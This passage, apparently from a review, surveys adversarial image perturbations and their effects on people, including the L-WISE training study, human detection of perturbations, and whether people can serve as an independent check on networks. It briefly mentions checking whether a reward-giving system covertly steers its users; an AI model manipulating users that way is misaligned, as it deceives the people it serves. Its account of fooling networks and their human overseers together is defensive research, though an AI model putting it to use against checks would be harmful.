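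In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since replaced the imitating network with a much smaller one that is easier to interpret. They propose using it to check whether a system that gives rewards is covertly steering its users.

### Teaching people with robust networks

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used perturbations to help people, computing them from robust networks and aiming them at the correct class. The networks learned from labelled pictures and used no data on how people respond.

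In the first experiment, people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original pictures to 84% on pictures perturbed with an L2 budget of 20. Ordinary photo enhancement did not help, even though it changed the pixels more. The network's score for the correct class also helped predict which unaltered pictures people would get wrong.

The researchers then taught beginners to tell apart four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. Learners saw 128 training pictures and found out after each answer whether they were right. In the L-WISE groups, the first pictures were easy and had a perturbation of length 8, or about 5 levels per value if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image. The pictures then became harder and the perturbations weaker. The last two blocks of training and the final test used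 only ordinary pictures, and the test gave no feedback.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Selected by difficulty only | 49% | 44% |
| Perturbed only | 58% | 45% |
| Selected and perturbed (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

Talbot and colleagues report that accuracy's margin above guessing, which would give 25%, grew by 33% to 72% across the three tasks. For moths, the gain was 13 percentage points. Training also took 20% to 23% less time. Adding selection to perturbation did not significantly improve accuracy, so perturbation alone may account for most of the benefit.

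Unlike the paired-choice experiments, this study shows an influence that continues after the perturbed picture is gone, at least for the few minutes until the test. But the perturbations strengthened features that were already relevant, such as the spots on a moth's wings, and the feedback told learners what to look for. A covert perturbation towards a wrong answer would have neither advantage. The method could still teach people something false by accident. The researchers warn that perturbed pictures of harmless moles tend to look alike, which hides how varied real moles are, and that the skin pictures came mostly from people with pale skin.

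### People as a check on networks

The experiments suggest that people are a very good check on a network's answers, but not a fully independent one, because perturbations have some effect on people too.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 pictures that fool a network, and a careful person would mislabel 20 of them even without a perturbation. If the perturbations raise that number to 30, both the network and the person will mislabel 30 pictures. If the same perturbations fool a second network 80% of the time, both networks will mislabel 800. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why replacing the person with another network would be a mistake, and why multiplying the two error rates as if they were unrelated would make the system look safer than it is.

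A person checking a network's answers has the greatest advantage over the network when the object is obvious. The advantage shrinks when the picture is ambiguous or the person has to hurry, because a weak signal can then change the person's answer. The pictures that a network passes on to a person are often ambiguous. Showing the person the network's answer first would make the person's answer even less independent of it.

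People are also better at naming what is in a picture than at noticing that it has been altered. Zhao and colleagues found that people missed most of the perturbed images even when they were looking for them. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face pictures and said which one was perturbed, or that they were the same. At 4 levels they were right 35% of the time, about what guessing among three answers would give. But with 780 judgements, the study could easily have missed a sensitivity of 2 or 3 points, so it doesn't conflict with the paired-choice results.

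Larger changes are easier for people to notice. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of pictures from "unrestricted" attacks, which have no fixed limit on how much they change each pixel. People easily told these pictures from real ones, although the attacks' designers had often called the changes imperceptible.

Elsayed and colleagues draw a more general lesson for security. If the brain resisted these attacks completely, engineers would know that a robust classifier is possible and could try to build one. If the brain can be fooled, they should perhaps concentrate on systems that stay secure even when some of their parts are fooled. People turned out to resist the attacks strongly but not completely, so both approaches make sense.

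### Is this a practical threat now?

The main reason for concern is that the attack is easy to carry out, because it needs no data about the people it targets. Those people typically feel that they are choosing arbitrarily, so they would have little reason to complain. Attackers may also gain access to better networks. Perturbations from robust networks already have much larger effects, though the perturbations were also allowed to be larger.

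Experiments on monkeys suggest that the visual system may respond more strongly than people's choices reveal. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tested their nearly invisible perturbations on sequences of image crops that imitated eye movements across a scene. The neurons responded about as strongly as in the standard laboratory set-up. But the method requires recordings from each animal and advance knowledge of every image, and its effect on perception is still untested.

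However, anyone who wants to influence people has more effective methods. A flattering photograph, better lighting or a change of clothes can shift choices by tens of points, as the edits to the hotels and houses did. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which people rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. An attacker would choose a faint perturbation only if the picture had to look unchanged, and the effect would be far smaller and might not extend to trust at all. Websites also compress uploaded pictures, and the paired-choice experiments did not test whether the effect on people persists after compression.

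For now, the risk to unattended classifiers and vision-language models is much more pressing.
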